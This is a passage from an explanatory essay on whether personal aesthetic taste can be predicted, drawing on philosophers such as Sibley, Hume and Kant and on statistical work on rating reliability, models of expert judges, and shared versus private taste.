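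In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) reached a related conclusion from how people use words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish". Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved, but it takes taste to see that it is delicate. Sibley accepts that the vase is delicate because of its colour and shape, but argues that no list of such features, however long, would oblige anyone to admit that it is.

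Sibley contrasts words like "delicate" with "intelligent". Being good at chess can count only in favour of calling someone intelligent, and nobody can deny that a person with enough abilities of this kind is intelligent. Pale colours and slender lines usually go with delicacy, but they go equally well with insipidity, so a painting with all of these features may be merely washed out. Similarly, a regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous. Sibley does allow that features can rule a word out. For example, a painting consisting of a few very pale blue and grey bars on a fawn ground can't be garish.

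Mary Mothersill, in *Beauty Restored* (1984), agreed that there are no laws of taste but held that some judgements of beauty are true. On her account, a thing is beautiful because of properties it shares only with things nobody could tell apart from it. If she is right, the properties that make one song beautiful can't be used to argue that a different song is beautiful.

David Hume, writing a generation before Kant, believed that art has rules but that people can discover them only by experience. *Of the Standard of Taste* treats these rules as general observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. Hume thought readers enjoyed the poet Ariosto for his other merits, despite his wild plots. But if the plots themselves gave the pleasure, he argued, critics would have to give up the rule against them: "If they are found to please, they cannot be faults".

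Hume also wanted rules to settle disputes. In a story he takes from *Don Quixote*, one man tastes a hint of leather in a barrel of good wine and another tastes iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. Like the key, an established rule of art gives a bad critic evidence that he has missed something. Where no rule settles a dispute, Hume relies on the joint verdict of critics with delicate perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* treats the rules and this joint verdict as two separate standards.

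The twentieth-century American philosopher Monroe Beardsley held that three general criteria, unity, intensity and complexity, always count in a work's favour, so a critic who praises one novel for its unity can't treat unity as a defect in the next. George Dickie defended the weaker claim that unity is always valuable when considered in isolation from a work's other properties. On his view, unity can still harm a particular work, for instance by making a comedy less lively.

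These criteria are consistent with Sibley's view, because he lists "unified" among the words that require taste to apply. Even if unity always counts in favour of a song, a program that measures tempo and loudness still has to determine whether the song is unified.

### Predicting a verdict without justifying it

Suppose a program's record of Ana's choices shows that she picks a sung track over an instrumental 80% of the time, so it predicts that she will prefer a new sung track to a new instrumental. If she hears both and prefers the instrumental, the prediction was wrong, but she has made no mistake. Nobody could use the prediction to prove to her that the sung track is better. Kant can therefore be right about proof even if the program predicts her choices correctly 80% of the time.

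Kant allows for this. He says that "all tulips are beautiful" is a generalisation from comparing many tulips, not a judgement of taste. He also lets critics look for the empirical rules that taste follows, provided they don't use them as proofs. A statistical model of Ana needs only rules of this kind, and they don't have to hold for anyone else.

Such rules can be arbitrary and still predict well. Astral Codex Ten's *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste*, a blog post that questions sophisticated taste, compares it with grammar and fashion. English speakers wince at "he goed", although it makes more sense than "he went". Some Americans won't wear white after Labor Day, in early September, for reasons the post presents as flimsy. A program could learn that rule from one person's wardrobe whether or not the rule has a point.

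Sam Goree, a computer scientist, makes a similar distinction about photographs in *The Problem With Beauty Equations*. Some algorithms can separate high-quality from low-quality images with over 90% accuracy on a benchmark, but he thinks they mostly reward one dramatic style. One gave just 58% to an Ansel Adams photograph of a man reading a newspaper in a wartime internment camp for Japanese Americans, a setting that raises the question of whether a free press can exist there. It also isn't clear whose judgement such an algorithm should give when two people disagree about a photograph. Goree proposes predicting how one specific person will respond, a problem he considers well defined and solvable.

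Sibley also explicitly sets aside taste in the sense of personal liking, so his argument doesn't address whether liking can be predicted. He even doubts a claim by the philosopher Arnold Isenberg that would make liking harder to predict. Isenberg wrote that no purely descriptive statement about a work would make anyone say in advance, "if it is true, I shall like that work so much the better". Sibley calls this "highly questionable", and it is false of anyone who reliably prefers songs with singing.

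Sibley's examples do suggest that prediction will be hard, though. If regular metre strengthens one poem and deadens another, no fixed weight for regularity can fit both, and the model needs weights for combinations of features. The eleven measures of paintings that Bethi and colleagues used form 55 pairs, so adding a weight for each pair raises the number of weights from 11 to 66. By the rough formula in the previous section, that increases the comparisons needed for a 10% error rate from about 140 to about 690. Sibley also remarks that a failed painting in the manner of Degas may be more like a successful one than either is like a good Fragonard. A program that predicts similar verdicts for similar paintings will be wrong about such cases unless its features capture the small differences.

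A 1934 review, *Birkhoff on Aesthetic Measure*, expresses doubt that analysing separate factors can contribute much to understanding a poem whose form and content have fused. That may be true, but whether such analysis can contribute much to prediction needs to be tested with data. The same applies to the music scholar's similar doubt in the previous section.

### Does a verdict require hearing the song?

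Kant's insistence on trying the dish himself anticipates what the British philosopher Richard Wollheim later called the acquaintance principle. According to this principle, judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience, and people can't pass them on except within narrow limits. If Ana tells Ben that a song lasts four minutes, he can repeat this as a fact, but if she tells him that it is beautiful, it seems odd for him to call it beautiful before he has heard it.

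Philosophers disagree about why this is odd. Robert Hopkins distinguishes two explanations. On the first, Ana's word can't give Ben knowledge that the song is beautiful. On the second, it can, but some norm forbids him to form an aesthetic judgement that way. Others reject the principle, because people seem to learn from a reliable critic that a film is good.

None of these positions rules out predicting a person's judgement. "Ana will find this song beautiful" is a claim about Ana, and Ben can have excellent evidence for it without hearing the song. If the principle is correct, Ana shouldn't treat the program's prediction as her own judgement, but she can use it to decide what to play.

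Kant held that a judgement of taste must be one's own, which matters for ratings data. He describes a young poet who gives in to public opinion against his own judgement because he wants recognition, and people who pretend to like a building so they won't seem to lack taste. A five-star rating from someone repeating a song's reputation looks just like one from someone who loved it. A model trained on both may predict future ratings well, but some of those ratings won't be judgements of taste in Kant's sense.

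### Songs that a single score can't rank

*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* argues that even comparisons between works have no rational basis, because the qualities a critic would have to compare are incommensurable, meaning they share no common measure. This argument is again about justification, but a related one affects prediction, because a scoring model assumes that, of any two songs, either one scores higher or both score the same.

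The small-improvement argument is meant to show that some preferences don't fit on a single scale. Ronald de Sousa gave an early version in 1974, and Joseph Raz made it his test for incommensurability in 1986. Suppose Ana knows a piano lament and a dance track well, and neither seems better to her. A sound engineer then removes a faint hiss from the dance track. She prefers the clean version to the hissing one, but she still doesn't think it better than the lament. If she had found the lament and the hissing track equally good, she would have found the clean version better than the lament. So they weren't equal to her, and since she also thought neither was better, no set of single scores fits all her judgements.

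Raz concludes that such things are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks they are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Her argument, adapted to songs, starts with a dance track so incompetent that Ana is sure the lament is better. If the bad track were improved in tiny steps, it would eventually be as good as the one she likes. Chang holds that no tiny step could turn two comparable songs into incomparable ones, so the lament must still be comparable with the good track. Critics answer that the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain is left.

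John Broome argues instead that "better" is vague. Just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, there may be no fact about whether the lament is better than the dance track. Some acceptable ways of making "better" more precise put the lament ahead and others put the dance track ahead, but all put the clean version ahead of the hissing one. A simpler explanation is that one song is better by Ana's own standards and she can't tell which.

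A model fitted only to Ana's choices can also mispredict new ones. Suppose she picks the clean version over the hissing one 94% of the time, and splits her choices evenly between the hissing version and the lament. The Bradley–Terry model must then give the hissing version and the lament equal scores, so it predicts that she will pick the clean version over the lament 94% of the time. She would probably do so barely more than half the time. The psychologist Amos Tversky discussed a similar example, which he credited to Leonard Savage, about choosing between trips to Paris and Rome when one of them comes with a dollar bonus.

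Thurstone's full law can account for this with one average score per song. Ana's responses to two versions of the same track rise and fall together, so even a small gap decides nearly every comparison between them. Her response to the lament varies independently. Suppose each response has a spread of 1 and removing the hiss adds 0.1 to the score. If her responses to the two versions have a correlation of 0.998, she picks the clean one 94% of the time. If her responses to the clean version and the lament are uncorrelated, the same gap means she picks the clean version only 53% of the time. So a tie that persists after a small improvement is evidence against Bradley–Terry, but choice frequencies alone don't show that the songs are incommensurable.

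A model can also stop assuming that Ana ranks every pair. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without that assumption. Later economists represented an incomplete ranking by a set of scoring functions, so that Ana prefers one song to another only if every function in the set agrees. Suppose she cares about melody and drive and gives melody a weight of anywhere from 40% to 60%, with the rest going to drive:

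| Song | Melody | Drive | Score at 40% melody | Score at 60% melody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lament | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Dance track with hiss | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Dance track without hiss | 4 | 7.2 | 5.92 | 5.28 |

The clean version beats the hissing one at every weight, but whether either beats the lament depends on the weight. If the dance track improved to a drive above 9, it would beat the lament throughout the range. Someone who shares Broome's view can use the same model and treat each weight as one way of making "better" precise.

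Allowing incomplete rankings creates two problems. First, the class of all incomplete rankings includes all the complete ones, which are already too flexible a class to learn. A modeller therefore has to restrict the larger class, for example to a range of weights like the one above. Second, the model doesn't predict which of two unranked songs Ana will play, although she will presumably play one of them.

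Ordinary preference data make it hard to tell whether Ana's ranking is incomplete. A forced choice records a pick even when she has no preference. With a "tie" button, like the one in Music Arena, she would click the same button whether the songs seemed equal to her or impossible to rank. Researchers who discard ties, as Bethi and colleagues did, lose even that information. A researcher would have to improve one of the songs slightly and ask Ana again to tell equality from incomparability.

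## How repeatable a person's judgements are, and what that allows a model

Asking Ana the same question again also shows how well any model could predict her answers. If she gives a song 8 out of 10 on Monday and 6 on Friday, a program that predicts one number for that song must get at least one rating wrong. Psychologists measure this inconsistency with test–retest reliability, the correlation between a person's ratings of the same things on two occasions. A correlation of 1 means the things keep exactly the same relative positions, and a correlation near 0 means Monday's ratings are almost no help in predicting Friday's.

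### Three ceilings

Suppose each of Ana's ratings has two parts. The stable part is the average rating she would give the song over many occasions, and the random part is whatever pushes her above or below that average on one of them. If the random parts on different days are unrelated, her Monday and Friday ratings agree only because of the stable part. Their correlation, the reliability $\rho$, is then the stable share of the total variance:

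$$\rho = \frac{V_{\text{stable}}}{V_{\text{stable}} + V_{\text{random}}}$$

No model can predict the random part, so the best possible model predicts the stable part exactly. Its correlation with Friday's ratings is their covariance, which is just $V_{\text{stable}}$, divided by the two standard deviations:

$$\frac{V_{\text{stable}}}{\sqrt{V_{\text{stable}}}\sqrt{V_{\text{stable}} + V_{\text{random}}}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

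With a reliability of 0.70, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.70}$, or about 0.84. This is higher than 0.70 because Monday's ratings contain random variation and the ideal model's predictions don't. A good enough model can therefore predict Ana's Friday ratings better than her Monday ratings do.

The ceiling also helps researchers interpret a mediocre score. A model whose predictions correlate 0.60 with Ana's single ratings correlates $0.60/\sqrt{0.70}$, or about 0.72, with the stable part of her taste. Asking her to rate each item twice and averaging the two ratings halves the random variance and raises the ceiling on the correlation from 0.84 to 0.91.

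People who build recommender systems more often measure error in rating points, using the root-mean-square error (RMSE). They square the difference between each prediction and the actual rating, average the squares and take the square root. If the random part of Ana's ratings has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a perfect predictor has an RMSE of $\sigma$. Two of her own ratings differ by more than that, because both contain random variation and the variances add up. Their RMSE is $d = \sqrt{2\sigma^2}$, so

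$$\sigma = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If a person's repeated ratings of the same items differ by an RMSE of one point, even a perfect predictor has an error of about 0.71 points. Recommender researchers call this minimum the "magic barrier". A model with a lower error on a set of recorded ratings has probably fitted the random variation in them, and it will do worse on new ones.

Choices need a different formula. Suppose that in every pair of songs, Ana has the same probability $p$ of picking the one she usually prefers. She gives the same answer twice if she picks that song both times or the other song both times, so her repeat rate is

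$$c = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2c - 1}}{2}$$

If she repeats 80% of her choices, $p$ is about 0.89, and a model that always names the song she usually prefers is right 89% of the time. In the first section, Ana picked song A over song B with a probability of 0.69. She would give the same answer twice 57% of the time, but a model that always predicted A would be right 69% of the time. For the same reason, a simulation of a person can in principle score above 100% when researchers divide its accuracy by the person's own consistency.

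The figure of 89% depends on every pair being equally hard. Suppose Ana always picks the same song in 60% of the pairs and picks at random in the other 40%. She still repeats 80% of her choices, all of the first group and half of the second. The best model would predict the same proportions correctly, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%. A repeat rate of 80% therefore means that the highest accuracy a model can reach is between 80% and 89%.

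Asking about each pair a third time doesn't narrow this range, because the two cases produce three identical answers equally often. Asking a fourth time does narrow it, because Ana's answers would split two against two on about 6% of the pairs if all were equally hard, but on about 15% if her answers were certain on some pairs and coin tosses on the rest.

### What can raise or lower a ceiling

All three formulas assume that the random parts of a person's judgements are unrelated from one occasion to the next. This can be false when people remember their earlier answers. If Ana gives a song 8 on a whim and then gives it 8 again because she remembers doing so, her reliability will be overestimated, and so will the ceiling for a model that hasn't seen her first rating.

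A change of taste has the opposite effect. If she has come to love jazz since Monday, her two sets of ratings disagree, but a model that accounted for the change could predict Friday's ratings better than the formula allows. Circumstances can do the same. She picks different music at the gym and at midnight, and the difference seems random only if the model lacks context as an input. A noise ceiling therefore applies to models with particular inputs and isn't a permanent limit on predicting the person.

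Reliability also depends on what people rate. Suppose the random part of Ana's film ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5 stars. If she rates a mixed collection, her stable opinions might have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, which gives a reliability of 0.85. If she rates only films she chose to watch, and her stable opinions of those have a standard deviation of 0.6 stars, her reliability falls to 0.59. She is equally erratic in both cases, so the lowest possible RMSE is still 0.5 stars. Comparing reliabilities between studies can therefore be misleading.

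### Films, pictures and wine

In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) asked 118 people to rate 100 films in three separate trials. The ratings had a reliability of 0.924, so a model's predictions could correlate with a single set of ratings at up to 0.96. The RMSE between pairs of trials ranged from 0.557 to 0.637 stars on a five-star scale.

Amatriain and colleagues treated this disagreement as a lower bound on the error of a recommender system. That bound is too high because the difference between two trials includes the noise of both, while a perfect predictor's error includes only the noise in the ratings it predicts. If the noise is independent and about equal in each trial, dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a bound of 0.39 to 0.45 stars. An error of 0.5 stars would seem impossible under the uncorrected bound, but a system with that error could still improve.

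People seem to be less consistent about pictures. Tractinsky and Klimov (2022) collected the evidence in *Beautiful secrets* because they wanted to replace passwords with a login based on taste. A user rates a set of attractive images and later logs in by picking out the ones they rated highly, which works only if people's tastes are stable and differ from one person to the next. One experiment they cite, by Vessel and Rubin, found average correlations between a person's repeated judgements of 0.67 for abstract images and 0.71 for real-world ones. A later study by Vessel and colleagues also found about 0.7. These figures put the ceiling for a model at 0.82 to 0.84.

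People differ widely in how consistently they rate images. In an earlier experiment by Tractinsky and colleagues, participants rated 50 images twice. The median correlation between the two rounds was 0.60, but individuals ranged from −0.09 to 0.90. A model could in principle correlate 0.95 with the ratings of the participant at 0.90, while the ratings of the participant at −0.09 may contain nothing stable to learn. The design probably caused some of the inconsistency, because participants saw each image for half a second in the first round and ten seconds in the second. Still, Tractinsky and Klimov suspect that some people aren't consistent enough to log in this way.

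They also cite a study by Pugach and colleagues that found rather low stability at every age, but they note that its images were few and very similar. One would expect low reliability from such a set even if the viewers were as consistent as other people.

Experts can be inconsistent too. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed tests of 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines, in which the organisers had hidden three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from Bronze to Gold. The judges' tastes are unlikely to have changed between samples, because all three were in the same flight.

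Medals exaggerate small differences in score. In the international scoring system that Bodington (2023) describes in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, Silver starts at 85 points and Gold at 90, so a judge who gives a wine 89 points one time and 90 the next changes its medal. But moving a wine from Bronze to Gold takes a change of more than five points.

Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Bodington's review cites research in which random error varied by judge and by wine. A single noise ceiling for a whole competition is therefore an average across judges and wines. A model might predict quite precisely which wines a judge will reject, but hardly at all which of the good ones will get Gold.

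### How a model can outdo the judge it copies

If a model can predict Ana's next rating better than her last rating does, a model of an expert might also make better decisions than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The 861 patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and about half had been diagnosed with psychosis. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire, and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

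For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best matched that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the real diagnoses to choose the weights. He then compared both the psychologist's ratings and this model's predictions with the diagnoses.

The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 86% of the models more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate, so the gain did not depend on testing the models on the patients used to build them.

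The task should have favoured the humans. The psychologist Paul Meehl had chosen it because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on patterns across several scores, which a weighted sum can't represent.

Goldberg explains the result with an equation from earlier research on judgement:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses. $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum of the test scores predicts the diagnoses, and $R_s$ measures how well a second weighted sum, fitted to the judge's ratings, predicts those ratings. $G$ is the correlation between the two sums, so it is high if the judge weighs the scores roughly as the best predictor of the diagnoses does. $C$ is the correlation between what the first sum leaves unexplained in the diagnoses and what the second leaves unexplained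 in the ratings. It is positive if the judge notices something useful that a weighted sum misses.

Across all the patients, the typical psychologist had a $G$ of 0.68, an $R_e$ of 0.46, an $R_s$ of 0.77 and a $C$ of 0.08. The equation then gives

$$r_a = (0.68 \times 0.46 \times 0.77) + (0.08 \times 0.89 \times 0.64) \approx 0.241 + 0.046 \approx 0.29$$

which matches the reported 0.28 apart from rounding and averaging. The model follows its own weights perfectly, so $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second term disappears. Its accuracy is $G R_e$, or $0.68 \times 0.46 \approx 0.31$. Replacing the psychologist with the model therefore gains 0.072 from consistency and loses 0.046 of insight that the weighted sum couldn't capture.

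$R_s$ is only a rough measure of consistency, because a judge who follows a complicated rule without any randomness also has an $R_s$ below 1. As a check, the first ceiling implies that if a model correlates 0.77 with a judge's ratings, the judge's reliability must be at least $0.77^2$, or 0.59.

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) relate the same equation to terms from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*. They connect $R_s$ with "occasion noise", a person's inconsistency from one occasion to another, and $R_e$ with "objective ignorance", which they often estimate as $1 - R_e^2$. For Goldberg's patients this estimate is 0.79, so even the best weighted sum, applied with perfect consistency, leaves most of the variation in the diagnoses unexplained.

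Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient to make a composite judge. Its accuracy was 0.35, better than the typical psychologist and the typical model, and its $R_s$ was 0.89. A model of the composite judge was less accurate, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random variation, so the model had less to gain from consistency and still lost the psychologists' useful insight. The drawback of averaging is that every psychologist has to assess every patient.

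### Are the judge's weights worth copying?

In 1971, Robyn Dawes, a colleague of Goldberg's in Oregon, suggested that Goldberg's result arose because a model extracts an expert's real policy from the noise around it. He retracted this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong." At his request, an assistant had built 10,000 models with random weights for each set of data, and the results surprised him. Only the direction of each weight was fixed, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in favour of a higher grade.

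*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports the following correlations with the true outcomes. Where there were several judges or models, the figure is the average of their correlations. The last column gives the correlations for weights that Dawes fitted to known outcomes and then tested on other cases.

| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
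|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

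The models of the judges predicted better than the judges themselves every time, but random weights did about as well as the models overall, and equal weights did better than both. So the judges' particular weights contributed little beyond correctly showing whether each factor should raise or lower the prediction. The evidence isn't equally strong in every row, since the admissions committee's 0.19 for the faculty ratings rests on only 23 students.

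Random weights work because different weighted sums of the same features tend to produce similar scores. If tempo and loudness are unrelated, a formula that counts tempo twice as heavily as loudness correlates 0.80 with one that does the reverse. If the two features have a correlation of 0.5, the formulas correlate 0.93. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that quite large departures from the best weights reduce accuracy only slightly. A model of Ana could therefore predict her judgements well with the wrong weights, and its success wouldn't show that tempo matters to her as much as the formula implies.

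Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones, as in three rows of the table, because small samples make them unstable. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 observations for each feature before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. By that rule, the eleven hand-designed measures of paintings that Bethi and colleagues used would require 165 to 220 ratings from each person.

Taste fits Dawes's conditions less neatly than university admissions do. Nearly everyone agrees that better test scores predict better grades, but Ana may like fast songs and Ben slow ones, so a modeller has to learn the direction of each weight from the person. If someone's ideal tempo is 110, their liking rises up to that tempo and falls beyond it, so no single direction fits. Dawes notes that a modeller can handle such a peak by recoding the feature, for instance as distance from the ideal, but that requires knowing where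 the ideal lies. Much of what is personal about taste may lie in the directions and ideals that Dawes could take for granted.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of judges are more accurate than the judges themselves. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and their models classified 72% correctly. But several of the ratios had very skewed distributions. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

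*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) isolates the effect of consistency. It uses records of 847 candidates for management jobs, in three datasets from two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then combined these ratings into an overall one. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

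They also ran two kinds of simulation, each 10,000 times per dataset. In one, they drew a random set of positive weights and applied it to every candidate. The other was identical except that they drew new weights for each candidate. Changing the weights between candidates roughly halved the average correlation with job performance, from 0.18 to 0.09 in the first dataset, from 0.34 to 0.16 in the second and from 0.24 to 0.12 in the third.

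The psychologists' own overall ratings had correlations of 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13 in the three datasets. In the first, 77% of the consistent random formulas were more accurate than the ratings. In the second and third, all 10,000 were, and the ratings were about as accurate as formulas whose weights changed at random for each candidate.

Each dataset pools ratings from between 23 and 30 psychologists, so the ratings could look inconsistent even if each psychologist was perfectly consistent. One might have been stricter than another, or cared more about leadership. Most had assessed too few candidates for Yu and Kuncel to analyse them separately. Goldberg's study is better evidence about individuals, because each of his psychologists rated all 861 patients.

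Judges also sometimes know things a formula doesn't. Meehl's standard example is a broken leg, a rare fact that overrides everything else. Yu and Kuncel note that their psychologists may have had extra information from interviews and résumés, and still did worse than the sums. They suspect that experts think they have found such exceptions more often than they really have.

### What "more accurate" could mean for taste

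In all these studies, the judgements could be checked against a fact, such as the patient's diagnosis, the student's grade or whether the firm survived. A psychologist who rates the same profile 4 before lunch and 8 after it must therefore be wrong at least once. If Ana gives a song the same two ratings, both may accurately report how much she enjoyed it at the time.

Goldberg quotes Dudycha and Naylor, who concluded that "the human should be removed from the system and replaced by his own strategy". This makes some sense for diagnosing patients, but much less for enjoying music.

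A model can still be more accurate than Ana in a modest sense, by predicting her future ratings better than her past ratings do. It can also come closer to the stable part of her taste than her ratings on a given evening do. At a reliability of 0.70, one set of her ratings correlates 0.84 with the stable part. A model that correlates more than 0.70 with her new ratings must correlate more than 0.84 with the stable part, so it would be a better guide to what she usually likes than asking her once. That might be what she wants when choosing songs for a long car journey.

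But the stable part of a person's ratings is an average, which isn't necessarily the correct verdict. If a lament leaves Ana cold nine times and moves her to tears the tenth, her average rating is low, yet the tenth hearing may be the one she values most. A model that treats the tenth rating as noise predicts her ratings well but misses that the song can move her. We can't tell from the statistics whether that rating was a mistake or whether she had discovered something in the song.

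Someone could compare Ana's judgements with an outside standard, such as the joint verdict of Hume's ideal critics. Goldberg's equation would then apply, with the critics' verdict in place of the diagnosis, and a model of Ana might agree with the critics more than she does. If it did, she would be a less reliable critic than her model, but that wouldn't mean she was mistaken about what she enjoys.

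Dawes proposed a simple formula to predict how well a couple get along, their rate of lovemaking minus their rate of fighting. At the University of Oregon, 27 people kept records of both, and the difference correlated 0.40 with how happy they said they were as a couple. The outcome here is the couple's own judgement, so if the formula gives them a high score and they say they are miserable, the formula is wrong.

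Another researcher, in Texas, found a much higher correlation of 0.81 among 28 couples. Dawes suggests that this may be because these people rated their happiness after keeping the records, and so could take them into account. One woman decided to divorce after realising that she was fighting more than loving. The records gave her a reason to change her judgement, but they don't show that she had judged her happiness inaccurately before.

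## Predicting one person's ratings from features and from other people's ratings

The stable part of Ana's ratings limits how accurately any model can predict them, but much of that part reflects taste she shares with other people. If nearly everyone likes a song, a program can predict that she will like it without having learned anything about her. A personal model should therefore be judged by how much better it predicts her ratings than everyone else's average does. The more people disagree, the more room there is to improve on that average.

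### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Suppose Ana gives song A 8 out of 10 and song B 4, while Ben gives both songs 5. The four ratings average 5.5. Song A's ratings average 1 point more than that, and Ana's ratings average 0.5 more. Her 8 for song A then breaks down as

$$8 = 5.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1$$

The first 1 reflects how much people like the song, the 0.5 reflects how generously Ana rates, and the last 1 is what those two don't explain. It may reflect her own particular liking for song A or a whim, and only asking her to rate the song again can help show which.

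In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp applied this reasoning to the attractiveness of faces. When many people rate the same faces twice, a researcher can estimate how much of the variance comes from each source. Differences between the faces' average ratings ($V_S$) measure shared taste. Stable differences in how particular people respond to particular faces ($V_{J \times S}$) measure private taste. Differences between people's average ratings ($V_J$) are harder to interpret, because someone who rates everything highly may really enjoy more things or may just use the scale differently. Hönekopp's "beholder index" gives private taste as a share of all taste, and it has two versions because of this ambiguity:

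$$bi_1 = \frac{V_{J \times S}}{V_{J \times S} + V_S} \qquad bi_2 = \frac{V_{J \times S} + V_J}{V_{J \times S} + V_S + V_J}$$

The index ranges from 0, if taste is entirely shared, to 1, if it is entirely private. For faces, Hönekopp found that private and shared taste contributed about equally.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used his method to compare faces with abstract art. They asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and to do so again a week later. About half the women rated according to their own taste, with these results:

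| Share of variance | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Differences in average rating | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| $bi_1$ | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| $bi_2$ | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Small differences between the two sessions make up the rest.

The other women had to rate the pictures as they thought people in general would. Their average ratings of the faces had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the women who used their own taste. For the paintings, the correlation was only 0.64. People seem to know much better which faces others find attractive than which abstract paintings others like.

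The table also shows that learning about one person's taste could improve predictions far more for abstract art than for faces. If we leave out differences in average rating, which don't affect how a person orders the pictures, a model that captured shared taste perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.43 with one woman's ratings of the paintings. A model that also captured her private taste would reach 0.86. For faces, the corresponding figures are 0.71 and 0.89.

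These shares depend on the pictures. If a researcher chose only faces of average attractiveness, shared taste would account for little of the variation in ratings, and the beholder index would rise. Leder and colleagues selected varied pictures to avoid this. They tested only young women, most of them psychology students, so the figures may not hold for everyone.

Disagreement also varies from picture to picture. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, assembled eight images with average beauty ratings between 3.5 and 4 out of 7. Ratings of a bookshop, some reeds, a farm and a house clustered around the middle. Ratings of a bull terrier, a plate of tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef tended to be either low or high. A model that predicts the average rating will be roughly right for most people on the farm but quite wrong on the tacos.

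### Does private taste run in families?

Researchers can study twins to find out where private taste comes from. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) reanalysed ratings that more than 1,500 Australian twins gave to abstract images, scenes and faces. Averaged over the three kinds of image, the correlation between two people's ratings was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. If Ana had an identical twin, the twin's ratings would predict hers only slightly better than a stranger's would.

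Genes made more difference to taste-typicality, which Bignardi and colleagues define as the correlation between a person's ratings and everyone else's average ratings. Genetic differences accounted for 36% of the variation in typicality for scenes and 33% for faces. They accounted for none of the variation for abstract images, where the environment that twins share accounted for 29%.

Earlier twin studies estimated the genetic contribution to individual face preferences at 22% and 30%. Bignardi and colleagues object that those studies used a measure much like typicality. Two people can differ equally from the average and still like completely different faces. Ana's genes may therefore affect how unusual her taste is without much affecting which unusual things she likes.

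### Learning from features and from other people

A program can learn one person's taste from their ratings by using the properties of the things rated, other people's ratings of them, or both.

The usual way to predict ratings from features is regression, which fits a weighted sum of the features to the ratings. In 2021 Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues predicted ratings of paintings this way. Some features were simple properties of the image, such as hue and contrast. Others were closer to what a viewer would notice, such as how abstract or dynamic the painting looked. A weighted sum of both kinds predicted people's ratings of paintings the researchers had left out of the fitting. But a regression will miss anything its features don't capture.

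Matrix factorisation needs no features. It works on a table with a row for each person, a column for each item and many empty cells:

| | Song D | Song E | Song F | Song G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 | 6 | ? |
| Cleo | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

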